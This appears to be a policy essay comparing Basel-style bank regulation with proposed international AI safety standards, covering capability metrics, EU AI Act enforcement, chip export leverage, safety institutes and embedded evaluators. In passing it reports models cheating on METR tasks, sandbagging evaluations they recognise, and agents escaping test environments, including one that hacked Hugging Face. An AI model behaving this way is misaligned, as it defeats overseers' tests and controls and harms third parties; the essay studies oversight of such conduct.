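| Plans for winding up a failed bank | Plans for shutting down a dangerous model | Some earlier company commitments to pause |
| Central banks' technical staff | A government unit that can check developers' claims | Testing bodies in Britain, the US and the EU |

The FATF model is mainly a way to pressure countries, while Basel III offers a way to decide what to require of companies. An AI body would need both. Both AI proposals are at an early stage. Mehta's metrics have no tested values, and Trager and colleagues assume that governments will first agree on minimum standards, which is the hard part.

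### The case for starting at home

An international minimum has no effect until a national authority applies it. The Basel Committee's members had bank supervisors long before they had a common capital rule, whereas the American agencies in Mehta's plan have no authority to enforce the proposed standard. Countries may therefore do better to build capable regulators first and compare their rules later. They would also learn more from trying several approaches than from adopting a single one, which could spread the same mistake everywhere. Romano made this argument about banks.

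Governments could also leave much of the work to private firms. Mehta describes a 2023 proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark for regulatory markets, in which governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators that compete to oversee developers. This could attract people a public agency could not afford to hire. But developers may prefer the most lenient regulator, so a government would need enough expertise to notice lax oversight and withdraw that regulator's licence.

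American politics also favours starting with a domestic standard. VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told 玉渊谭天 that federal cooperation with China might be slow, but that California could try out a framework and then extend it.

However, the fear of acting alone that stopped the American bank agencies in 1986 could also discourage countries from regulating AI. Ho and colleagues noted in 2023 that opponents of AI regulation were already citing national competitiveness. Trager and colleagues add that people can use many models online from anywhere, so a country that regulates only its own developers is still exposed to foreign models.

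The banking history suggests that domestic rules can lead to a common standard. The American agencies' failed attempt to act alone gave them a draft and a reason to look for partners. The same could happen in AI if a government proposes a serious national rule and the country's developers demand that foreign competitors follow it too. Voluntary promises create less of this pressure because a company can stop keeping them if they prove expensive.

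### What could take the place of the capital ratio

The Basel ratio divides a bank's capital, which can absorb losses, by its risk-weighted assets, which measure its exposure. A supervisor can calculate this ratio because both are amounts of money. For AI, training compute and capability thresholds describe the exposure, meaning how much harm a model might do. A safety case describes the protection against that harm, but exposure and protection have no common unit.

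| | Can someone measure it? | Can supervisors compare it between developers? | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, approximately | Yes, with common counting rules | Partly, from chip and data-centre records |
| Capability thresholds | Yes, but results depend on the test and scoring | Only with the same tests | Only with good access to the model |
| Safety cases | No single number | With difficulty | An expert can check the argument, but the evidence comes largely from the developer |

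Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. For many language models, a common approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the small pieces of text the model learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This model falls just below that threshold, but would exceed it with 120 billion parameters.

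Compute is an attractive measure because a developer knows how much it will use before building the model. An outsider could estimate it from the number of chips and how long they ran. Trager and colleagues suggest exploring a register of specialised AI chips with unique identity numbers, which would make this easier. But compute is a poor guide to danger. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of the computing needed for a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Part of that fall presumably comes from better algorithms, which would let later models be just as capable with fewer operations and stay below a fixed threshold.

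### Capability thresholds and the METR example

A capability threshold is closer to what governments worry about. It sets a level of ability, such as being able to carry out a serious cyberattack, above which a developer must add safeguards. Some companies already have such thresholds, but each defines its own. A common standard would need a common test, and even the same test can produce very different results.

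METR, an American research organisation, estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. Its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 was 11.3 hours, 71 hours, or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the model's cheating. METR did not consider these figures robust.

A made-up example shows why scoring matters. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks of the same length, solves 40 honestly, fails 30 and cheats on the other 30.

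| Treatment of cheating | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 40 of 100, or 40% |
| Leave it out | 40 of 70, or 57% |
| Count it as success | 70 of 100, or 70% |

The model's behaviour is the same under every rule, but it misses the halfway mark under one and passes it under the others. If a standard required strong safeguards at 40 hours, a working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt on METR's lowest figure and well above the threshold on the other two.

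A committee could agree on how to score cheating, as the Basel members agreed on how to treat unrealised gains on shares. If it always counted cheating as failure, results would be easier to compare. But the rule might hide the risk the test was meant to reveal, because a model that finds a clever way around a test may also find a way around its safeguards.

Another problem is that some models can recognise an evaluation and deliberately do badly in it, according to evidence Mehta cites. A low score may therefore mean that a model lacks a dangerous ability or that it did not show that ability in the test. Banking has no close parallel because, although a banker can hide bad loans from an inspector, the loans do not behave differently during the inspection.

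### Safety cases and combined scores

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer might argue that its model cannot help an amateur make a biological weapon, or that it can, but filters block such requests. A reviewer can then challenge each step. Safety cases suit a technology that changes quickly because developers can revise the argument as the technology changes.

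The same flexibility makes safety cases hard to compare. One developer might rely on its model's lack of dangerous abilities and another on its filters, and two competent reviewers could disagree about which case is stronger. The developer also chooses much of the evidence and knows the model better than the reviewer does, an advantage banks also had with their internal models.

Mehta tries to get closer to a ratio by combining several measures. His estimate of exposure, called Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR), is:

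ECAR = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are scores from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the industry. A model that used 5 × 10²⁵ operations and scored 0.8 for autonomy and 0.5 for reach would have an exposure of 2 × 10²⁵. If another evaluator scored it 0.6 and 0.3, its exposure would be 9 × 10²⁴, less than half as much. Mehta proposes standard scoring tables so that trained evaluators reach the same answer, and wants developers to publish their own figure next to the standard one.

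Relative scores also create a problem when the industry advances. If another company builds a system twice as autonomous as the previous leader, a model that scored 0.8 for autonomy drops to 0.4 and its exposure halves, though it is no less dangerous. Mehta considers it an advantage that the scale moves with the industry. That makes sense for ranking models, but it could relax the rules for older ones just as the industry becomes riskier.

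To measure protection, he proposes scoring how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure and counting the hours experts spend trying to make it misbehave. He weights those hours by the testers' independence and access. Provisionally, an hour with full access counts as 1 and an hour with only ordinary outside access counts as 0.2.

Suppose a developer's own staff test a model for 10,000 hours with full access, and the standard gives them an independence weight of 0.3. Their work counts as 3,000 hours. If a fully independent safety institute tests the model for 1,000 hours from outside, its work counts as 200 hours, but with full access it would count as 1,000. A developer can therefore raise its total by giving outside testers more access. The total still measures effort, and a thousand hours of testing may find nothing because the model is safe or because the testers looked in the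 wrong places.

Mehta acknowledges that the comparison with banking has limits. A bank's accounts have to balance, which gives an auditor something to check, and nothing similar exists for AI capability. Lenders and investors constantly reassess a bank's risk, but no market does this for a model. He also accepts that ratios and buffers could give false assurance if the underlying numbers are weak, and he wants to test his metrics in a pilot before anyone relies on them.

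### Could a crude first standard still be useful?

Defenders of Basel I argue that a simple rule can be worth having even when everyone knows it is inaccurate. Any supervisor could apply the crude risk weights, which made banks in different countries roughly comparable, and the committee could then improve the rule. Far more countries applied Basel I than adopted its more precise successors in full, which gives this argument some support.

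A crude AI standard might use training compute to decide which models it covers. Developers of those models would have to run a fixed set of tests, count cheating in an agreed way and publish how much access outside testers had. An outsider could check most of this without deciding whether the model was safe. The standard would also give supervisors several years of comparable results, which they would need to set a sensible minimum.

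Companies and governments might mistake compliance for proof of safety. A developer could train a model to do well on the required tests, much as banks exploited Basel I's broad categories. Mistakes may also be harder to repair than in banking. As Mehta points out, a central bank can lend to banks that turn out to have too little capital, but no equivalent rescue exists once a dangerous system has spread. A crude standard would therefore be safer as a way to decide which models need closer examination than as permission to release them.

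An AI safety standard would also need to be revised much faster than the Basel standards, which took sixteen years to go from Basel I to Basel II. If the cost of training a model of a given ability kept falling tenfold every two years, it would fall by a factor of 100 million in sixteen years. The rate may not last, but even four years of it would cut the cost a hundredfold, enough to let many more developers train models that only a few could train when the committee chose its threshold.

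## Whether markets would carry an AI safety standard abroad

If a few states agreed on an AI safety standard, most countries would have had no part in writing it, as with the 1988 capital accord. The market pressure that helped the accord to spread depended on four conditions, each of which held at least partly in banking:

1. Outsiders needed something the members controlled. Japanese banks relied on New York and London for their dollars.
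2. Members could tell who complied. They could easily check that a country had an 8% rule, though not that its banks valued their loans honestly.
3. Refusal cost the members less than the outsiders. New York would have missed the Japanese banks' business, but those banks could hardly have worked internationally without New York.
4. No other supplier filled the gap. No other centre could match the two cities together, and Hong Kong drew up similar entry tests.

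An AI standard could spread through four channels, and none of them clearly meets all four conditions:

| Channel | Do outsiders need it? | Can members check compliance? | Does refusal cost members less? | Are substitutes scarce? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales in members' markets | Large developers do | Partly | Only against small developers | Partly |
| Access to the most capable models | Yes, for some uses | Partly | Uncertain | No |
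| Chips and cloud computing | Yes, to train large models | Partly | Yes, while chips are scarce | Yes, for most countries |
| Insurers, investors and large customers | Some companies do | Poorly | Often not | No |

### Selling models in the European Union

The EU is the main test of the first channel because its AI Act already reaches foreign developers. According to the European Commission, the Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to any company that places one on the EU market, wherever the company is based and even if the model is free. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules in stages:

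1. It can demand documents and other information.
2. It can evaluate the model itself.
3. It can ask the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can first hold talks with the developer and make any promises from them binding.
4. It can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

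The two maximum fines are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million, while one with a turnover of €50 million could owe €15 million, or 30% of its turnover.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes what the Commission's AI Office expects of a foreign developer. The company should have checked whether its model counts as general-purpose and whether it poses systemic risk, prepared its documents, appointed a representative in the EU, and either signed the EU's code of practice or found another way to meet the same requirements. If its model poses systemic risk, it must also meet the EU AI Act's testing and reporting duties. In return, the company can sell to European customers.

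The EU deals directly with AI developers, so a Korean company can satisfy the AI Office without any change in Korean law. In banking, a host country judged the home supervisor as well as the bank, which gave governments a reason to improve supervision when their banks wanted to expand abroad. The EU's AI rules require nothing of foreign governments, so many companies could follow them even if few countries wrote them into law.

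The first months of enforcement suggest that the Commission cannot easily tell who complies. It sent its first formal requests in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The other asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Chinese companies also received requests, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

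The developers answered the safety questions. But in November the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission still lacked an overall picture of the incidents in which AI agents had escaped their test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she said the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that companies did not always know what their own agents were doing. By then the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second round of questions.

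An open letter to EU leaders, summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), argues that the most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations and that the EU needs the capacity to verify them. The Commission is building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), but staff may be harder to find. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the research group Pour Demain, which judged the AI Office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

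Some of the most worrying behaviour may also fall outside the law. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites lawyers who think the Act's research exemption covers such tests. Virkkunen says the rules apply throughout a model's life. If the lawyers are right, a developer could meet every condition for selling in Europe and still run dangerous tests before release.

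The EU can credibly threaten to withdraw a small developer's model from the market if few Europeans would miss it. But withdrawing a leading American model would take a tool away from European companies, and Washington would probably object. Crum (2025) notes in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* that the Trump administration had already pushed back prominently against the EU's digital rules and penalties. The EU therefore has the least leverage over the companies whose models probably pose the greatest risks, and less than New York and London had over Japanese banks in 1987.

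A developer can also comply in Europe alone. Suppose it makes a yearly profit of 100, of which 15 comes from the EU, and has three choices:

| Choice | Cost |
|---|---|
| Follow the EU rule everywhere | 5 |
| Make a separate European version | 3 |
| Leave the EU | 15 |

A company will make a separate version for the EU if that costs less than following the rule everywhere, and the rule will then stop at the EU's border. Otherwise, it will follow the rule everywhere. Labels and filters are easy to change for one region. Safety tests and protection against theft are more likely to benefit customers everywhere, because a developer trains a large model once and secures the same files for all of them. The parts of the EU's AI Act closest to a safety standard may therefore spread best through companies.

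### Have the EU's AI rules spread?

People who expect markets to carry an AI safety standard abroad usually call this the Brussels effect, a term that *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) traces to a 2012 paper by the legal scholar Anu Bradford. Companies may apply EU rules worldwide because one version of a product is cheaper than two, and foreign governments may copy the rules into law. Both happened with the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. Crum reports that Apple and Google adopted its standards for their global markets, and that it inspired laws in California and Brazil.

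AI companies have followed the EU further than governments have. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that in July 2026, shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI explained how its safety work matched the code. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), signatories must give the AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria for managing risk.

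But companies may have other reasons to write such frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists frameworks by Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, so the practice has spread beyond the United States, Europe and China. However, Naver published its framework in 2024, before the EU's code existed. Large American developers also have a domestic reason, because California's SB 53 requires them to publish frameworks.

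Evidence from companies' privacy policies is less favourable. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI companies' policies still used the GDPR's vocabulary but showed only faint traces of the AI Act. Only Mistral, a French company, referred to the Act explicitly, and it did so in a supplementary document. However, the study came out before enforcement began, and companies would not normally describe tests for dangerous abilities in a privacy policy. The study is therefore better evidence that the Act has not repeated the GDPR's success in privacy than that companies have ignored its safety rules.

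Few legislatures have copied the Act. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* named Peru as the main country with laws that echo the Act. It found similar frameworks being drafted only in Canada and Brazil, and both drafts were stuck in the legislative process. Norway was incorporating the Act into its own law. Britain, Japan, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand and Switzerland had all chosen lighter approaches.

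South Korea's AI Basic Act uses the EU's language of risk and transparency but requires no outside audit before launch. Its maximum fine is 30 million won, about €21,000, which a large developer could treat as a minor expense. The shared language could make Korea's rules look closer to the EU's than they are, much as the newer bank standards looked widespread when counts included any country with one Basel component.

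*Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) found that national strategies were becoming more alike in relying on research and innovation. Governments can copy one another's investment plans without copying any restrictions on developers.

Companies could still get the rules written into national law. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) expects Guatemalan companies that want European customers to comply first and then lobby for the same rules at home, so that local competitors face the same costs. Nigerian banks did something similar with the Basel standards. But the Guatemalan case is a prediction, and it depends on exporters having enough influence to change the law.

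The EU has also weakened the AI Act as an example for other governments by delaying part of it. It postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The delay did not affect its powers over general-purpose models, but a government considering a similar law could see that the EU was not ready to apply all of its own. Csernatoni (2025) warned in *The EU's AI Power Play* that the shift towards deregulation could damage the EU's credibility as a rule-maker.

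Crum wrote in August 2025 that it was too early to measure the Act's worldwide effect. That is still a reasonable view, because the Commission has had its enforcement powers for only a few months and much of the evidence against the Brussels effect predates those powers. Crum expected countries to learn selectively from one another, because nobody yet knew which rules would work.

### Access to the most capable models

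Members could control who may use their developers' best models instead of who may sell to their citizens. Ho and colleagues suggested in 2023 that access to such models might encourage countries to join an international agreement, although they called the idea speculative. They also noted that developers may not want to export to countries with unsuitable rules, for fear of misuse or theft of their technology. Those countries could reassure developers by adopting a common standard.

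A developer might withhold cyber capabilities like those of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In September 2026 OpenAI said Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk, the highest on the company's scale. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. A bank or power company could use such a model to find weaknesses in its systems before an attacker does.

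If access depended on a common standard, the bank would have to show that it could keep the model secure, control which employees used it and report misuse. Its government might have to investigate and punish abuses. Customers normally send their requests to the developer's computers, so the developer could monitor those requests and cut off a customer that broke the rules. But the developer would find it harder to tell whether a request came from a bank testing its own network or a criminal testing someone else's.

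For now, OpenAI decides who gets Astra's full capabilities, and no foreign country can gain access by adopting a safety standard. Refusing access to countries that haven't adopted the standard would also harm members. Attackers could get into members' systems through a foreign hospital or port without good defences, and a developer would lose paying customers.

Cutting off foreign customers can backfire if they switch to another supplier, because later threats to cut them off become less effective. Zhang (2026), in *欧盟的“有条件需要”*, a Chinese commentary that relies partly on the Financial Times, reports that in June 2026 the United States placed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models and that one of them, Fable 5, briefly went offline worldwide. The government later lifted the controls. At that month's G7 summit, Emmanuel Macron warned that if the United States could switch off access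 overnight, it would hurt AI companies as well as their European customers. According to Zhang, the shock encouraged European companies to use Chinese models instead.

### Open models and Chinese suppliers

Many of those Chinese models are openly released, so anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind closed ones. If that gap lasted, a country that refused the standard would stay about four months behind one that accepted it. For most businesses, a four-month lead would be a small reward for accepting a costly set of rules.

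The gap may matter more in some fields. An attacker with a four-month lead could find weaknesses that nobody has yet repaired, so defenders would want the newest model. The gap in a particular skill can also be larger than the average. But once developers release a comparable model openly, nobody can take back the downloaded copies. A host supervisor could end BCCI's local business by closing its branch, whereas the Commission can order a developer to stop offering an open model in the EU, but people would still have their copies.

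Lower prices make the substitutes more attractive. Zhang reports that the company Lindy cut the cost of running its AI by about 95% by switching from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek, and that Floxy, an Estonian company, saved about 92%. These are only two examples, and companies that save a lot are more likely to publicise it. Siemens, a larger company, has also agreed to build Alibaba's Qwen models into some of its industrial software.

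The EU's rules still apply to a model with systemic risk if it is released under an open licence, but such a licence can make them hard to enforce, especially against a developer that has no European office or assets and earns little in Europe from a model it gives away. According to Zhang, Chinese developers were also absent from the roughly 190 organisations that had signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content by early August 2026. They may still be following the law, because the code is voluntary and developers can comply in other ways.

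These problems would be much smaller if China helped write the standard and applied it to its own developers. The main alternative to American models would then come with similar safety requirements. Zhang also says that Chinese restrictions on exporting advanced models could constrain developers that want to expand in Europe. If Beijing kept the best models at home, for safety or any other reason, fewer substitutes would be available abroad.

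### Chips and cloud computing

Open models weaken control over who can use AI, but someone still has to train them, which takes a large number of advanced chips. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A training run of 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, then takes:

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or about 290,000 chip-days

A developer with 5,000 chips would need about two months to train the model. Running the finished model takes far less computing power. A model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 2 × 10¹¹ operations to produce each token, so even one such chip could in principle produce 2,000 tokens a second. In practice it would be slower, and the model might not fit on one chip, but a small company could afford several. Withholding chips can therefore stop a country from training a large model without stopping it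 from using one.

Trager and colleagues' plan for certifying countries includes export controls on chips as an option. To keep its supply, a country outside the founding group might have to register its chips, stop companies from reselling them to countries that had not met the standard, and make its developers run the required tests. In return, its companies could build data centres and train their own models. The members could count the chips they sold, but would find it harder to find out where they ended up and how foreign developers used them.

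Cloud computing, in which a company rents time on someone else's chips, is easier to control than chip sales. The provider knows how much computing a customer uses and can ask for proof of safety testing before a very large training run. It can also cut off a customer that breaks the rules, whereas a seller cannot easily recover chips from a foreign warehouse. A customer could avoid these checks by using a provider in a country without them, or by splitting its work among several providers.

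While chips are scarce, a seller loses little by refusing a customer, because another customer will buy the chips. If supply catches up with demand, refusing a customer means losing a sale. The American, Japanese and Dutch governments have already accepted such losses by restricting sales of some AI chips and chip-making equipment to China.

But those controls do little to spread a safety standard, because their main purpose is to limit a rival. A Chinese developer cannot get the chips by testing its models more carefully or reporting more incidents. Japan's banks could keep their place in New York and London by meeting the 8% rule. China has been offered no comparable bargain, so the controls mainly give it a reason to develop its own chips. Doing so would eventually weaken the members' leverage over China and any country it supplied.

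Supporters of using chips as leverage can reply that chip supply is more concentrated than banking ever was. In the 1980s many banks could lend dollars, and a bank shut out of New York could still do some business elsewhere. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips. A few governments could agree on conditions of sale, and a country planning its first large data centres would struggle to find an equally good supplier.

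This argument is strong for countries that want to train models but have no chip industry. For them, chips may meet the four conditions better than anything New York or London offered. The argument is weaker for countries that only want to use AI, since they can download a model and run it on far fewer chips. Concentrated supply also does not ensure that its owners will agree on what to ask for. The governments that control the machines and chips would have to offer access in exchange for safety, including to countries they regard as competitors.

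### Insurers, investors and large customers

Private companies could spread a standard without waiting for governments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* suggests that public assessments of developers' frameworks would help investors judge their exposure to AI risks. The assessments could also help companies that build AI into their products see which operational or legal risks they might inherit. An insurer could ask for similar evidence before covering damage caused by an AI agent.

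A developer would have to submit to an outside test and let customers see the results, but in return it might gain cheaper insurance, more investment or a large contract. Crum argues that AI companies may welcome regulation for these benefits, since they cannot create enough trust in their products by themselves. This motive resembles the reputational motive for adopting Basel standards and has the same weakness. An investor can read that a developer has a safety framework, but cannot easily tell whether its staff follow it.

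There is little evidence so far that private buyers put safety ahead of price. *Fears grow over companies' use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* (Hodge, 2026) reports that regulators worry companies are taking on significant risk without realising it, either by choosing cheaper Chinese tools or by using open-source software that relies on them. A customer that does not know which model its software uses cannot demand that the model meet a standard.

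Insurance might discourage companies from switching to untested models, but the price difference is large. Suppose a company spends €1 million a year on a tested American model and could save €900,000 by switching to an untested open one. Its insurer thinks the switch would raise the yearly chance of a €10 million loss from 1% to 2%. The extra expected loss is only €100,000, so the company would switch even if the insurer charged twice that. It would stay with the tested model only if the insurer put the additional risk at about nine percentage points or refused cover, and insurers have few past losses from which to estimate that risk.

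## Whether AI supervisors could press one another, and how quickly

Private buyers see little of what happens inside an AI company, which leaves much of the checking to governments. Bank supervisors could demand records that no investor saw, and they could criticise one another's rules with some effect. They had four advantages that AI supervisors have only in part:

| Bank supervisors | AI supervisors |
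|---|---|
| Legal powers over banks at home | The EU has them over developers, but the American and British institutes rely on developers' consent |
| Confidential data from every bank | Access to some models by agreement; the EU can demand documents |
| Long-serving staff who met often | Mostly new bodies, founded since 2023, whose network meets about twice a year |
| An agreed text to grade against | A first guidance document on testing, from July 2026 |

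### What the safety institutes can demand

The EU's AI Office differs from the other institutes because the information requests it made in August 2026 had legal force. Britain's AI Security Institute has no statutory right to see a model before release, so it tests only what developers agree to share.

The American institute is in a similar position. The government recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its third name since 2023. In August 2026, the White House also finalised a framework for testing how well models can hack. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the framework is voluntary, although it came only weeks after rogue agents had breached companies.

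This limits what supervisors could achieve by pressing one another. If British officials persuaded their American colleagues that a model needed more testing, the Americans could pass the request on to the developer but could not require the testing.

Bank supervisors have sometimes managed without legal powers. The Bank of England had no legal mandate to supervise until 1979, but banks needed its goodwill, partly because it could lend to them in a crisis. AI developers depend much less on safety institutes. Developers' governments can press them in other ways, such as the export controls the United States briefly placed on Anthropic's models, but the institutes do not control those measures.

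### Joint tests and the first guidance

The institutes' network has run three joint tests, the first in November 2024. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, describes the second, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third covered agents, which are AI programs that plan and carry out tasks by themselves. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. The network published the results in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

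In the third test, the participants were more interested in how to run such tests than in how the models scored. This made sense for a new method, but it meant that supervisors got no results they could use against another country's developers. The United States, where most frontier developers are, is not on the published lists of participants in the second and third tests.

Even a good joint test may be a poor guide to how a model will behave in ordinary use. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a safety research group, says it is very hard to draw conclusions beyond the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, adds that results are less reliable for several agents working together than for a single model.

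The network has since concentrated on these problems. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, its members agreed to focus on the science of measurement, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. They completed their first guidance on best practice in time for a meeting in Seoul the following July, as the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports. This guidance covers how to test a model, so it is more like a manual for bank examiners than Basel's 8% capital rule.

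Sharing the tests themselves may be harder. In October 2026 the company Scale AI released DualChem, the first test it had developed with CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve harmless or dangerous purposes. Scale tried them on about 30 frontier models. A typical model answered about half correctly, and the best about 67%. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could be dangerous.

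Scale keeps the test data private because a developer could otherwise train a model on it. Sharing such a test with nine foreign supervisors makes a leak more likely, but they cannot check the results without it. The Basel Committee could publish its whole formula because a bank still needed real capital to satisfy it.

The institutes could also work through other standard-setters. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, rated three possible groups:

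| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten countries and the EU that signed the Seoul declaration on AI in 2024 | High | Low | High |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High |
| The broad membership of the ISO/IEC committee on AI | Low | High | Low |

ISO and IEC are private bodies in which national delegations write technical standards, and they typically revise a standard only every five years. Fort thinks the three groups could work in parallel. She would have the Seoul signatories work on safety thresholds and the group that includes China work on plans for responding to incidents. The United States and China have since begun to discuss something close to her second suggestion.

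### Evaluators inside the companies

The newest scrutiny comes from private evaluators who work inside the companies. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo's business is evaluating AI models, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the timing of the incident supports it.

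In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, citing the supervisors who work inside some banks as a precedent. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started. The company said it wanted to be accountable but could not publish everything, because some information would help malicious users or was commercially sensitive.

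CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received office space, company computers and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They may publish without the company's approval. Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of a model's design. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR can say so publicly if it thinks the cuts go too far. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access for evaluators. Those at the lowest level, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, need permission to publish.

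OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, is narrower. It involves four organisations:

- Apollo Research has six people there for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses its right to explain publicly what limited the work.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and reward.
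- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the company's own tests for behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to OpenAI employees and that none could read the staff's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).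 OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments existed yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

The comparison with bank examiners makes both programmes look stronger than they are. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR's staff have social ties to the companies and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Anthropic has also chosen Accenture as an evaluator, although the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

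Gyges wrote a month before the terms came out, and METR's freedom to publish addresses part of his criticism. But METR can only report a serious fault, whereas a bank examiner can have a regulator order the bank to fix it. Foreign supervisors would learn no more than any other reader of METR's report. METR works at both companies, so it may help these supervisors most by describing the two in comparable terms. However, Anthropic withholds some information because evaluators may also work for its competitors.

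A developer has less control over scrutiny that the law requires. Illinois is due to require audits from 2028, and the EU can already fine developers. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A lawsuit can reveal internal documents, but only after the harm has happened and for one company at a time.

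### How a review of one state's supervision might run

Basel peer reviews mostly compare a member's written rules with the agreed text. Few countries have detailed rules for frontier AI, so reviewers would also have to examine what the supervisor does, as the IMF does with bank supervisors. Suppose Britain, Japan and Singapore supplied a team to review the United States:

1. The network's members would first agree on a short list of requirements. For example, a supervisor must be able to examine the most capable models before developers use them internally, must receive prompt reports of serious incidents, and must have staff who can check a developer's claims.
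2. The American authorities would grade themselves and submit their laws, staff numbers and a list of the models they had examined.
3. The team would choose two models and one incident, read the files, and ask what the supervisor knew and what it did about it.
4. The team would repeat some of the tests.
5. It would grade each requirement, give the Americans time to correct faults, and publish the report with their reply.

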